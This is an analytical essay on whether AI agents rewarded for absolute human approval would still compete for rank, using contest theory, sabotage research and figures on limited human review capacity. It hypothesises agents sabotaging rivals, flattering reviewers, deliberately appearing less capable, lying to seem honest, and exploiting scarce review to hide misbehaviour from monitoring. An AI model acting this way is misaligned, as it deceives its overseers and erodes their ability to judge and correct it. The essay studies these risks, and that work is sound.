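# Whether agents rewarded only for absolute approval still learn to compete for rank

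## What is an absolute approval reward, and why might it avoid status competition?

Brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could learn to do more or less anything a person can, and would learn it in roughly the way the human brain does. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the organisation Astera, argues in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* that nobody knows how to use one safely. One approach to this problem is to study what in the brain makes some people honest and kind. Perhaps programmers could write a version of it into a machine.

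Byrnes thinks people learn honesty and good manners largely because they want others to think well of them. He calls this drive Approval Reward. People feel good when someone they like or admire feels good about them, and bad when that person feels bad about them. An AGI with this drive might learn honesty and good manners in much the same way. But people who care what others think of them also compete for status, as when they compete for promotions and resent the colleagues who get them. Would an AGI do the same if its programmers rewarded it only for how much approval it received, and never for receiving more than someone else?

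### How a brain-like AGI would learn

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes classes brain-like AGI as "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning". In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to make higher rewards more likely. "Model-based" means that the system also learns a world model, which represents what leads to what, and can use it to test a plan before acting. The critic is a learned value function that predicts future reward, which makes some situations attractive before any reward has arrived. The actor picks thoughts and actions, favouring those that the critic rates highly.

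The reward comes from a separate component, the reward function. The human one evolved, and it makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. Byrnes places it around the hypothalamus and brainstem. In an AGI, programmers would write the reward function. Byrnes explains in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) that the source code would have a slot for it, which the programmers could fill with anything they liked. Which reward function they should choose is an open problem.

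Suppose a household robot's reward function gives a positive number when its owner is pleased. The robot happens to clear the table, which pleases the owner, so it receives a reward. Its critic then learns to associate a clear table with future reward. The next morning, the robot uses its world model to compare clearing the table with leaving it, and the critic scores clearing it higher, even though nobody wrote a rule about tables.

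If the robot wants a clear table only because that pleases the owner, the want is instrumental. A want is terminal if the agent wants the thing for its own sake. In a learner of this kind, an instrumental want can become terminal. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes defines a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and that now seems good "as an end in itself". He adds that because the learning never stops, a desire that no longer predicts reward soon goes away.

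One human peculiarity matters for approval in particular. People can get a reward merely by thinking. It dawns on someone that a puzzling remark an hour ago was a compliment, and the glow comes now, with nobody else in the room. Approval Reward works this way too, so that imagining a friend's good opinion gives some of the pleasure of hearing it. Almost no reinforcement learner in the research literature has a reward function like that, as Byrnes points out in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025). Suppose a programmer secretly pressed a reward button every time a robot followed the rules. Byrnes expects a robot that wants people to notice it following the rules, with deceit underneath, and no pride in the rules at all. Real Approval Reward would need explicit code, and he says that nobody yet knows how to write it. (Large language models already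 show some approval-seeking, since they imitate people who have the drive. Byrnes does not expect them to scale to AGI and leaves them aside.)

### Four social rewards from one circuit

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes that Approval Reward comes from a "compassion / spite circuit" deep in the brain. Suppose that Tom notices Maria. Innate detectors for faces and voices trigger a signal in his brainstem that means, in effect, "another person". The signal briefly cuts off his attention to his own bodily sensations, so whatever feeling is active in his mind at that instant is his guess at how Maria feels. If he guesses that she is pleased, he gets a positive reward if he regards her as a friend and a negative one if he regards her as an enemy. Byrnes calls this switch the "friend (+) vs enemy (–) parameter". The size of the reward depends on Tom's momentary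 arousal, which tracks how much is at stake for him with this person, so a boss's smile counts for more than a neighbour's.

Nothing in this circuit checks what Maria is thinking about. But it fires hardest when she looks Tom in the eye or calls his name, and at those moments she is usually thinking about Tom. Over time he comes to want Maria to be happy, and also, as a somewhat separate matter, to be happy *with him*. Two questions (is she a friend, and is she thinking about Tom?) then give four kinds of reward:

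| | Maria's mind is on something else | Maria is thinking about Tom |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: Tom wants her to feel good | Approval Reward: Tom wants her to like him, admire him and give him credit |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: Tom wants her to suffer | Provocation Reward: Tom wants to pick a fight with her |

The circuit is a hypothesis. Byrnes doesn't know where the friend-or-enemy cells are, but guesses that they are somewhere in the medial hypothalamus. He considers the specific social instincts the most speculative part of his account, "oversimplified at best". The animal evidence he cites is only suggestive. Rats will free a trapped companion, but only if they feel friendly towards it, and he could find no evidence either way on whether a rat will go out of its way to hurt a rat it hates. When a reader of *Social drives 1* proposed psychology experiments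 to test the idea, Byrnes replied that he could explain most of the results whichever way they came out, so there are currently few tests that the theory could fail.

Some of that need not stop a designer, who could program the four rewards, or two of them, into a machine even if the human brain turns out to work differently. But human experience would then be a less reliable guide to how the machine would behave, and having that guide was most of the appeal of copying people.

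### Keeping approval and dropping spite

Byrnes wants both rewards in the top row of the table, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, and neither in the bottom row. Sympathy Reward alone worries him because a powerful agent that cared only about people feeling pleasure might strap everyone down on heroin drips. Approval Reward discourages this because people would hate it, and an agent that cares what they think has a reason to respect what they want.

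He would remove the bottom row by simply fixing the friend-or-enemy parameter at "friend" permanently, so that Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward never arise. He argues that a machine without spite could still stand up to a bully, because sympathy for the victims and ordinary means-end reasoning are enough.

I̶t̶ ̶i̶s̶

 a good answer, and it cuts both ways. If an agent without spite can fight a bully because fighting is useful, it can fight a rival for the same reason.

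The circuit detects other people's feelings by briefly simulating them, and Byrnes warns that an AGI lacking a major human emotion may simulate them badly. Programmers might have to leave in a little spite, or switch it on only during training. A commenter on the *Notes* suspects, without offering a mechanism, that the friendly and hostile halves are one structure, so a more capable system would increasingly resist having them split. Byrnes suspects that different groups of cells run the two halves, which would make the split easier, but this is also a guess.

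An exchange about envy in the comments on *Social drives 1* shows what the edit would achieve if it worked. A reader asked whether "enemy" might really mean "threat to my status", since people feel a pang when a friend wins an award. Byrnes doesn't think envy is a social instinct at all. He treats it as frustrated craving. Seeing Sally's juice makes someone think of juice when they can't have any. Because Sally caused that unpleasant feeling, they start to see her as more of an "enemy", and her misfortunes start to look attractive. With the parameter fixed at "friend", this last step cannot happen. An agent could still lose out to Sally and want the juice, but it wouldn't enjoy seeing her go thirsty.

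### Absolute and relative reward

What remains is a reward for how people feel about the agent. Byrnes gives no formula for it, and nothing in his description compares one agent's approval with another's. A simple formula brings out why that matters. Let *A*ᵢ be the approval that agent *i* receives, as its reward function measures it. An absolute approval reward depends on that quantity alone:

*r*ᵢ = *f*(*A*ᵢ)

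where *f* rises with *A*ᵢ. A relative reward depends on the gap between the agent and everyone else:

*r*ᵢ = *g*(*A*ᵢ − the average approval of the other agents)

where *g* rises with the gap.

Suppose an agent with one rival can choose between two outcomes. In the first, it receives 50 units of approval and the rival receives 40. In the second, it receives 60 and the rival receives 80. Under the absolute reward, the agent prefers the second outcome because it receives more approval, and the rival's approval doesn't affect its reward. Under the relative reward, it prefers the first, giving up 10 units of approval to lead by 10 rather than trail by 20.

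An article in Nautilus asks whether we want our own group to do "well" or merely "better than" another group. It observes that in a tight pennant race, a hated rival's loss to a third team is as good as a win. The rival's loss is a purely relative reward, because it improves our team's standing without our team scoring a run.

An absolute reward might avoid status competition because it depends only on the agent's own approval, which gives the agent no direct reason to hold rivals down. If a rival's approval rises while the agent's stays fixed, the relative reward falls but the absolute reward doesn't change. Suppose the agent has 50 units of approval and its rival has 40, and the agent could give up 5 units to lower the rival's approval by 30. Doing so would raise the relative reward, because the agent's lead would grow from 10 to 35, but it would lower the absolute reward by 5.

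Indifference is fairly weak protection. If harming the rival had no downside for the agent, the absolute reward would give it no reason to refrain. Sympathy Reward might give it one if the rival is a person, but perhaps not if the rival is another AI, since Byrnes would tune the AGI to care specifically about people.

The hope that an absolute reward avoids status competition depends on holding the agent's own approval fixed, but a rival's gain may lower that approval where the things that bring it are scarce, such as an audience's attention or a post that only one candidate can fill. An agent with a purely absolute reward may then learn to outdo rivals or hold them back as a means to its own approval, at least where it gains more than it loses by doing so. Byrnes himself lists jockeying for credit and prestige-seeking among the effects of Approval Reward in people.

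This challenge is an inference that combines Byrnes's account of the drive with a point about scarcity. It is not among the three failure modes he discusses at length in the *Notes*. The closest of those is a superintelligence that wants admiration and gets it by brainwashing people into adoring fans. That scenario has one machine and its audience, and Byrnes says he mostly has a single dominant AI in mind. Rivalry needs at least two parties, whether machines or people, who want the same audience.

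### Prestige and dominance

"Status" covers two things that should be kept apart here: dominance, in which others fear someone who intimidates them, and prestige, in which others admire someone's skill or expertise. Cheng et al. (2010) credit Henrich and Gil-White with the distinction. *Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng et al., 2013) found that people who took either route gained influence in their groups, both on a behavioural measure and as judged by group members and outside observers. In a second study, which used an eye tracker, viewers of video clips looked longer at dominant people and at prestigious people than at those who were low on both. Group members liked prestigious people but did not much like dominant ones.

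Byrnes attributes the two routes to separate drives. Wanting to be admired comes from the compassion / spite circuit. Wanting to be feared comes from what he calls the "drive to feel feared", which would have its own circuit, and he sees no use for it in making an AGI safe. In *Social status part 2/2*, he also doubts that people have an innate drive to lead as such. He thinks they want admiration or fear from others, and that these wants tend to put them in leading positions. Whether people innately want status for itself is disputed, but his proposal doesn't require that they do.

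So an AGI with Approval Reward and no drive to feel feared would not directly want dominance, and if the finding about liking carries over, bullying would be a poor way to earn approval. But it could still compete for prestige, which doesn't require making anyone afraid. It could do this by doing better work, which most people would welcome, but also by taking credit for a colleague's work or letting a colleague's mistake stand until the right person notices.

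Byrnes expects an AGI that learns what to be proud of by watching what wins a particular person's approval to develop "a conventional status drive", and to lie and cheat, because seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. He sees pride as a possible safeguard. Approval Reward also leads people to want to be someone the people they admire would respect, even when nobody is looking. An agent that took pride in fairness would therefore have a reason to leave its rivals alone that doesn't depend on how much approval it would gain. He thinks such motives can survive even an extreme imbalance of power, but only in "a certain kind of setup", which he has not yet worked out how to build.

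## When does wanting more approval make an agent act against its rivals?

Suppose two AI research assistants work for the same editor. She reads for ten hours a week, and each assistant earns approval in proportion to the hours she spends on its drafts. Both have an absolute approval reward, so each is rewarded only for its own approval, not for how it compares with the other. But she can't spend the same hour on both assistants' drafts, and each has an incentive to get more of her time.

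### When the total is fixed

Let *B* be the total approval available and *n* the number of agents who want it. If nothing the agents do can change *B*, then agent *i* receives whatever the others don't:

*A*ᵢ = *B* − (the approval of all the other agents together)

Since *B* is constant, *A*ᵢ can rise only if the quantity in brackets falls. An agent that maximises its own approval therefore minimises everyone else's combined approval, even though its reward function does not include their approval.

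When total approval is fixed at *B*, absolute and relative reward rank every outcome in the same order. The relative reward subtracts the average approval of the other agents, which is (*B* − *A*ᵢ)/(*n* − 1). With two agents, this makes the relative score 2*A*ᵢ − *B*, which rises exactly when *A*ᵢ rises. With more agents, the multiplier on *A*ᵢ is smaller, but the ranking is the same. Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, makes the same point about zero-sum games in general. The earlier example, where an absolute agent took 60 units while its rival took 80, depended on a total that could grow from 90 to 140, so that choice can't arise when the total is fixed.

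If several agents share an audience with a fixed amount of approval to give, programmers could reward each agent only for how much approval it receives and still get agents that behave as if they wanted to be ahead of one another.

Wanting more approval can make an agent act against its rivals only if three conditions hold. First, the approval has to be rival, meaning that when one agent gets more, less is left for the others. If an editor has two assistants, her hours are rival, but her belief that an assistant is honest is not, because she can believe it of both. Second, the agents together have to want more approval than there is. Third, an agent has to be able to affect who gets it. If the editor divided her week by tossing a coin, each assistant would lose whenever the other won, but nothing it did would help, so a reinforcement learner would have nothing to learn.

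Whether the editor's time runs short depends partly on the reward function. Suppose she needs only six of her ten hours to read all of the two assistants' drafts. If each assistant's reward keeps rising with approval, each has a reason to write more, and they will go on writing until her ten hours are full. A capped reward, which stops rising at a set amount, could prevent this. How closely human approval resembles the editor's limited hours is an empirical question.

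### How hard absolute agents compete

The fixed-total argument gives the direction of the conflict but not its size. To estimate the size, economists often use a contest model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980. Agent *i* spends effort *e*ᵢ and receives *B* × *e*ᵢ/*S*, where *S* is the total effort of all the agents. Economists usually read the fraction *e*ᵢ/*S* as the chance of winning one indivisible prize. *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, also gives an example in which the fraction is a share of something the agents produce together. This reading fits an editor's time better.

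Effort must cost something, or the agents would never stop. An absolute approval reward has no term for effort, so the natural cost is approval that the agent could have earned elsewhere. An hour spent courting the editor is an hour not spent helping some other grateful person. If we measure effort in those units, the agent's net approval is

*B* × *e*ᵢ/*S* − *e*ᵢ

To find the best level of effort, hold the other agents' efforts fixed and ask what a little more would bring. Differentiating with respect to *e*ᵢ gives the extra approval, and the agent should keep going until this equals the extra cost, which is 1:

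*B* × (*S* − *e*ᵢ)/*S*² = 1

If the agents are all alike, they all spend the same amount *e*, and *S* = *ne*. Substituting that in gives

*e* = *B*(*n* − 1)/*n*²

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. When *B* = 100, two agents put in 25 units of effort each, receive 50 each, and are left with 25. If one of them cut its effort to 16 or raised it to 36, it would be left with about 23. Ten agents put in 9 each, or 90 in total, and each is left with 1.

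All ten agents would be better off if none of them made any effort and the editor split her time evenly, leaving each with 10. But when the others make no effort, an agent can get the whole 100 with the smallest effort. So the even split doesn't last, even among agents that have no ill will toward each other.

Tullock's full model raises each effort to a power, which sets how strongly effort affects the split. Leininger restates the result that equilibrium effort is proportional to that power, within the range where this kind of equilibrium exists. At a power of one half, our two agents would each put in an effort of 12.5 instead of 25. At a power close to zero, the editor divides her time almost evenly whatever they do, so they put in almost no effort. The condition that an agent can affect who gets the approval is therefore a matter of degree.

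### What changes under a relative reward

A relative reward, based on net approval, gives the same agents a larger effective prize. With two agents, each unit that one takes from the other widens the gap by two, because one agent gains a unit and the other loses it. They therefore behave as agents with absolute rewards would if the prize were 200. In general, the relative reward multiplies the effective prize by *n*/(*n* − 1). Putting this larger prize into the earlier formula gives an effort of *B*/*n* each, so total effort is exactly *B* however many agents there are.

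| Number of agents | Absolute reward: effort each | Absolute reward: total | Relative reward: effort each | Relative reward: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 100 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 1 | 100 |

The extra effort is a form of spite. Suppose both agents are exerting 25 units of effort and one raises its effort to 35. Its net approval falls from 25 to 23.3, so an absolute agent wouldn't do this. But its rival's net approval falls from 25 to 16.7, and a relative agent would give up 1.7 to make its rival lose 8.3. srconstantin (2019), in *Is Stupidity Strength?*, makes the same distinction for animals, arguing that competing for a resource isn't generally spiteful, since the winner gets the resource, but overinvesting in the competition can be.

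An absolute reward thus helps most when there are few agents. With one rival it halves the effort spent against rivals, and with nine it reduces that effort by a tenth. With a hundred it makes almost no difference, because taking one unit of approval from the group barely lowers its average, so an agent rewarded for relative approval gains little more than one rewarded for absolute approval.

The advantage also disappears in two circumstances, even with a single rival. One is what Leininger calls a transfer contest, where the losers supply the winner's prize. Suppose two assistants already have plenty of approval, and the editor will move 100 units from the loser to the winner. Winning instead of losing is now worth 200 to an absolute agent, since it gains 100 instead of losing 100, so it will spend 50, exactly as a relative agent would in the ordinary contest. An agent that makes no effort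 still loses 100 if its rival wins. An agent defending approval it already holds may therefore fight harder than one seeking new approval.

Selection can also lead agents to act against their rivals. Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, looked for an evolutionarily stable level of effort, meaning that once everyone uses it, a lone deviant can't do better than the rest. In a small population, this is the level that agents seeking relative success would choose, because a deviant can get ahead by hurting the others more than it hurts itself. If the split depends strongly enough on effort, the population's total effort exceeds the value of the prize. Developers who trained a handful of agents against one another and kept copying the highest scorer might select for relative success in the same way, regardless of the reward function.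 This is an inference from a theory about evolving populations.

### Spoiling a rival's approval

So far the agents could only put in more effort. An assistant might instead withhold a source that the other one needs, or make sure the editor hears about the other's mistakes. This is spoiling, which means accepting a loss to reduce a rival's approval. Treating total approval as fixed makes little sense once agents can spoil, because an editor who loses faith in one assistant might read less.

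Whether an absolute agent gains by spoiling depends on the spillover share, the fraction of the rival's lost approval that passes to the agent who caused the loss. Suppose that the agent gives up 1 unit of approval to spoil and its only rival loses 20. If the spillover share is *s*, the agent's own approval changes by 20*s* − 1, so an absolute agent will spoil only if *s* is greater than 0.05. A relative agent also counts the 20 units that its rival loses, so it comes out 19 units ahead even if *s* is zero.

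In this setting, when the spillover share is 0.05 or less, only an agent rewarded for relative approval acts against its rival. Above 0.05, an agent rewarded for absolute approval does so too.

The threshold for *s* is the agent's loss from spoiling divided by the damage the spoiling does. If the agent lost 10 units, *s* would have to exceed 0.5, and if it lost more than 20, no spillover would be enough. The loss should include the chance that the editor finds out and thinks less of the agent. Pride in fairness, or sympathy for a human rival, would add to the loss and so raise the threshold.

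*Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) gives an example from the 1890s, when the owner of the National Cash Register Company employed salesmen who sold nothing. They followed rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and persuaded customers to cancel the orders they had just placed. The paper notes that this kept the market open for the company to sell its own machines later. Those later sales were the spillover, and the company would have gained nothing from the cancellations if the shopkeepers had given up on cash registers altogether.

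Agents usually spoil less when they have more rivals. Suppose the 20 units the victim loses are split evenly among all the other agents, including the spoiler. With one rival, the spoiler gets all 20. With ten, it gets 2, which is still more than the 1 unit it gives up to spoil, but with twenty it gets only 1 and breaks even. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon because the saboteur's other rivals also benefit from it. A relative agent that compares itself with its rivals' average faces a similar limit. Even if none of the victim's loss goes to other agents, it gains by spoiling one of ten rivals, because their average falls by 2, but not by spoiling one of twenty, because their average falls by only 1.

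That argument depends heavily on the even spread. If the editor always turns to her second favourite when she loses faith in her favourite, the second favourite's spillover share is close to 1, however many assistants rank below it. The second favourite would then have a strong incentive to spoil, and the rest would have very little.

### Sabotage in tournaments

Economists have studied this kind of behaviour mostly in promotion tournaments, where a firm gives a better-paid job to whoever performs best. Workers in the standard models want the salary and wouldn't mind if all their colleagues got it too, so their reward is absolute. Only the firm's rule for awarding the job compares them with each other, and that is enough to make them act against their colleagues.

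Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argued that when rewards depend on relative comparisons, compressing salaries reduces uncooperative behaviour. Chowdhury and Gürtler explain why in their survey of the work that followed. A worker who sabotages at all will keep doing so until the gain from a little more equals its cost:

(increase in the chance of winning) × (winner's prize − loser's prize) = (extra cost of sabotage)

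Narrowing the gap between the prizes makes the left side smaller, so the worker stops sooner. It also weakens the reason to work hard, so firms may hesitate to do it.

The survey distinguishes sabotage, which people commit expecting a material benefit, from what economists call nastiness, where people destroy someone else's money because they enjoy it. This is the distinction between instrumental and terminal wants. An agent rewarded for absolute approval starts with only an instrumental reason to sabotage its rivals, so it should stop when sabotage no longer increases its approval, as long as it hasn't come to want sabotage for its own sake.

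The evidence broadly fits the model. When Spanish football raised the reward for a win from two league points to three, teams fielded more attackers but also more defenders, and they committed more fouls. In laboratory tournaments, people sabotage more when the gap between prizes is wider. An experiment by Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm is closer to our subject because participants rated one another's work. They marked their rivals down, and expecting to be marked down made people less willing to work.

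Most of these results come from sport and the laboratory, because ordinary workplaces rarely have records of sabotage. The results may also reflect motives other than the instrumental one. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe an experiment by Charness, Masclet and Villeval in which everyone received a fixed wage, so beating the others brought no money. Some people still paid to damage others' performance when they learned how they ranked. An agent that wanted only the wage would have had no reason to pay, so humans probably sabotage rivals more than an agent that cared only about absolute approval would.

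Outdoing rivals and sabotaging them are both ways to compete for rank, but they respond differently to the number of rivals. As more absolute agents join a contest, their combined effort rises towards the whole value of the prize. Sabotage tends to fade if a saboteur can only hit one rival at a time, because each victim matters less. An experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch found that the size of the tournament made no difference to sabotage, but in their design one act reduced every opponent's output. An AI that could persuade the editor to distrust all the other assistants at once would also harm every rival with one act, so having many rivals wouldn't protect any of them.

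Outdoing rivals and spoiling their work also affect the audience differently. The contest model treats effort as pure loss, but if an assistant outdoes its rivals by checking its sources more carefully, the editor gets better drafts. It might equally spend the effort on flattering her. The model doesn't specify which, since an agent picks whatever gains the most approval for the least effort. Spoiling is usually worse for everyone except the spoiler, though exposing a rival's real errors or lies can be a public service.

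In theory and experiments, researchers mostly find that saboteurs in contests with three or more players target the strongest rival. People who expect this hold back early to avoid taking the lead. An AI agent in the same position would have a reason to look less capable than it is while its rivals were watching, which would make it harder for its developers to judge its abilities.

### When agents don't know their rivals, or effort is cheap

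The numbers in the table apply when each agent knows how many rivals it has. If an agent doesn't know, its effort changes but the conflict remains. Leininger gives a formula from Lim and Matros for contests in which each potential rival takes part with a fixed probability. If *B* is 100 and there is a 50% chance that a single rival takes part, the agent's effort is 12.5 instead of 25.

A reinforcement learner might learn to compete without knowing about its rivals. If more effort reliably brings more of the editor's time, the critic can learn to value effort even if the world model doesn't represent anyone who gets less of that time as a result. Spoiling is harder to discover by chance, because the agent has to connect its own approval with something that happens to somebody else. An agent with a good world model could make that connection by planning, before it had ever tried spoiling.

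The model also assumes that agents give up approval elsewhere when they put effort into competing. If each unit of effort takes away half as much approval, the agents do twice as much of it and still give up the same amount, so an AI that gives up less per unit of effort would not compete less wastefully. If effort takes away no approval, they keep going until they run out of time or computing power, and with a fixed total, absolute and relative agents do exactly the same thing.

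### How repeated dealings can sustain restraint

The last big simplification is that the agents meet only once. Colleagues usually meet again, so they have something to lose by competing too hard.

Suppose our two assistants face the same contest every week. They could both make no effort and take 50 each. Either one could cheat by making a tiny effort and taking nearly all of the 100. But the other could then return to the equilibrium effort of 25 forever, after which each would net only 25 a week. Game theorists call this threat a grim trigger.

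Whether the agents can sustain complete restraint depends on their discount factor, which is how much they value a reward next week compared with the same reward now. With a factor of 2/3, restraint is worth 50 × 3 = 150, because the weights 1, 2/3, 4/9 and so on add up to 3. Cheating is worth 100 now plus 25 × 2 = 50 later, because the weights after the first add up to 2, so its total is also 150. The agents can therefore sustain complete restraint if their discount factor is at least 2/3.

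In *Collusion in Large Contests*, Brookins and Jindapon (2024) derive the general condition for full restraint, a discount factor of at least *n*/(*n* + 1). For ten agents this is 10/11, or about 0.91. Larger groups need more patience because each agent's share of *B* under restraint is smaller, while a cheater still gets all of it. Partial restraint needs much less patience. If our two assistants agree to spend 10 each instead of 25, each nets 40. Cheating on that agreement nets at most about 47, and by Brookins and Jindapon's formula a discount factor of 0.31 is enough to deter it.

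Boudreau and Shunda (2015), in *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Contests with Noise*, find that restraint is easier to sustain when luck plays a larger part in the outcome and harder when the prize is larger. In their model, adding players can make restraint easier or harder to sustain.

People show some of this restraint, but not reliably. *Indefinitely repeated contests* (Brookins, Ryvkin and Smyth, 2021) found that people spent less when they expected a contest to go on for longer, though the effect weakened with experience. In the longer treatments, they also cooperated less when the prize was divided in proportion to effort, as the editor's time is, than when one winner took everything, a difference the theory does not predict. An earlier version of the study, of the same title, found no support for the main prediction. The later paper deserves more weight because it used better procedures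 and entirely new data, but the effect is too inconsistent to rely on.

Early results from Brookins and Jindapon are consistent with this. They had people compete in groups of four for a prize of 120, for which the one-off equilibrium effort is 22.5 units. People spent about 11 units less with a discount factor of 0.8, which is just enough for complete restraint, than with a factor of 0.5. However, effort started at roughly 40 units with the higher factor and above 50 with the lower one, much more than the model predicts for absolute agents even in a single meeting. Effort fell as people gained experience.

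Repetition can also deter spoiling. Chowdhury and Gürtler report laboratory evidence that people sabotage less when their victims can retaliate. But the victims have to know who did it, and an assistant that quietly fails to pass on a useful source may never be found out. Bolle, Tan and Zizzo also found that the damage could escalate when people could retaliate against retaliation.

A designer could encourage this restraint by making agents patient and having them deal with each other often, but the restraint is a form of collusion in which the agents agree to reduce their effort. The editor is better off if that effort went into flattery, but if it went into careful work, her two assistants have learned to work less carefully.

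## Which kinds of human approval run short?

The editor's limit of ten hours a week was an assumption of the example. Real people show approval by spending time on someone, relying on her, giving her money or a better job, or simply thinking well of her, and some of these kinds of approval never run out.

### Attention, trust, resources and good opinion

Attention is the clearest case of a rival good. In a 1971 essay that Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length, Herbert Simon argues that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so a world rich in information is poor in attention, just as a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. He adds that most of the burden falls on the recipient. An editor might need an hour to read a draft that an AI assistant wrote in seconds.

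Even attention can sometimes be shared, since an hour spent on a draft that two assistants wrote together counts for both.

Trust is partly rival, because the word covers both a belief and a decision. The editor can believe that all her assistants are honest, but she may need only one of them to do the final fact-check. Belief also becomes rival when assistants contradict each other, since she can't believe both the one who says a quotation is genuine and the one who says it's a forgery. Trust also takes attention to build. She has to check an assistant's work for a while before she has grounds to rely on it, and if she never does, its honesty won't earn it her trust.

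Computing power, money and deployment are limited at any given moment, so giving more to one recipient leaves less for others. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave safety work about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026. A larger share for safety would have left a smaller share for other work. Deployment is a little different because a company can run a million copies of a popular model without using it up, but a customer who wants only one assistant has room for only one model.

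These resources can matter to an agent rewarded for absolute approval even though none of them is approval. They can lead to approval later, as when wide deployment gives a model more users who might approve of it. Programmers may also use them to measure approval, for example by counting each payment for a model as approval.

Good opinion, by contrast, is non-rival. A teacher who thinks well of one pupil can think just as well of all the others. An agent rewarded only for what people thought of it would have little reason to hold others back.

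### How a good opinion reaches the agent

An opinion that never reaches the agent can't reward it. Byrnes's *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* describes Approval Reward as firing most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other and one of them seems to feel good. A person can think well of one agent without thinking less of another, but the attention that conveys this approval is limited, and giving it to one agent leaves less for others. This is the strongest link between Approval Reward and scarcity, though the scarcity conclusion is inferred from Byrnes's account.

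A rough formula shows what follows. Let *q*ᵢ be how well the editor thinks of assistant *i*, from 0 to 1, and let *h*ᵢ be the hours she spends with it. Suppose the approval that reaches the assistant is

*A*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ

If a user rates two assistants at 0.9 and gives each five hours, each receives 4.5 units of approval (the rating multiplied by the hours). An assistant that raised its rating to a perfect 1 would gain 0.5, and its rival would lose nothing. If it took two hours from its rival instead, it would gain 1.8 and the rival would lose 1.8. Once people think well of an agent, it can gain much more by getting more of their time than by improving their opinion of it.

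A higher rating also gives an assistant more reason to compete for her time. An extra hour of her time is worth 0.9 to an assistant she rates at 0.9, and 0.5 to one she rates at 0.5. So if this formula is roughly right, making agents more likeable wouldn't stop them competing for attention, and might make them compete harder.

The shortage is probably worst around important people, because their approval counts for more in Byrnes's circuit. Many agents may want a director's time, but she has no more of it than anyone else.

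A good objection to this argument is that imagined approval is rewarding too. Byrnes suspects that Approval Reward fires thousands of times a day, often with nobody around. Imagining a friend's approval takes none of the friend's time, and ten thousand agents could imagine the same person's approval at once. Each of these rewards is weaker than one received face to face, but many small rewards could add up to more than a few large ones. An AGI that got most of its Approval Reward this way might need only enough of a person's time to learn what she admires. Much of the argument therefore depends on how much an agent would rely on real attention, which is an open question.

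### How many judgements people can make

A reviewer who spends five minutes on each judgement and works eight hours a day without breaks can make 96 judgements a day. Mint reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, puts the number at over 30,000. The reviewer would need about 313 working days to judge 30,000 agents once each.

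Five minutes is an assumption, but changing it doesn't rescue her:

| Minutes per judgement | Judgements per reviewer per day | Reviewers needed to judge 30,000 agents once a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 63 |
| 5 | 96 | 313 |
| 30 | 16 | 1,875 |

The figures give an idea of how little attention people could give each brain-like AGI if a company ran that many and each learned from the approval it received. They don't show that Anthropic has 30,000 rivals for its staff's approval, because copies of one model that share what they learn may be closer to one agent than to 30,000.

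Agents also produce many things to judge. In *The Gaps Agent-Scale Engineering Just Exposed*, Lee (2026) relays Anthropic's account that the number of changes it merged into its code rose from roughly 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September. At five minutes per change, 26 reviewers could have read a day's changes in May, but September would have required more than 300. Anthropic had warned in June, in *When AI builds itself*, that human review would become the bottleneck if people couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

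One way to cope is to let software choose what people see. According to Mint, Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity each week for more automated review and passes about 50 of them to humans. At five minutes each, reading all 100,000 would take about 208 people working full time, while one person could read the 50 in about four hours.

This attention goes to suspected misbehaviour, so an agent would rather avoid it. A shortage of reviewers can therefore help an agent that has something to hide. It may also help one whose arguments sound right but aren't. Simon remarks that we often can't refute a fast talker until the next day, when we find the hole in the argument, but a reviewer with five minutes per judgement has to decide before then.

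*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that set out to double its output with AI, where people mostly did not review more to keep up. Instead, the company sent work around human reviewers. The share of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that received at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The median reviewer went on writing about three reviews with comments a month, far fewer than 96 a day.

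That result fits the claim that human attention is limited, but it complicates the contest model's assumption of a fixed total. When people ran out of time, they left some work unreviewed. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes an extreme case at StrongDM, a company whose instructions to its agents forbid humans to review code, so agents there can't compete for a human reviewer's approval. Replacing human reviewers with automated graders may ease the shortage, but an agent rewarded only for human approval would still have an incentive to seek whatever human attention was left.

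Human authors may be getting less attention from reviewers too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in open-source AI projects. As AI-written code spread, reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every type of change, and the rate for other changes fell to about the rate for AI-written ones. We'd expect this if AI output was using up reviewers' time, but authors may also have been catching more mistakes before review.

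The same study found that AI-written changes were typically less likely to get a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so it may be due to a few people who submitted many changes rather than reluctance to read AI-written code.

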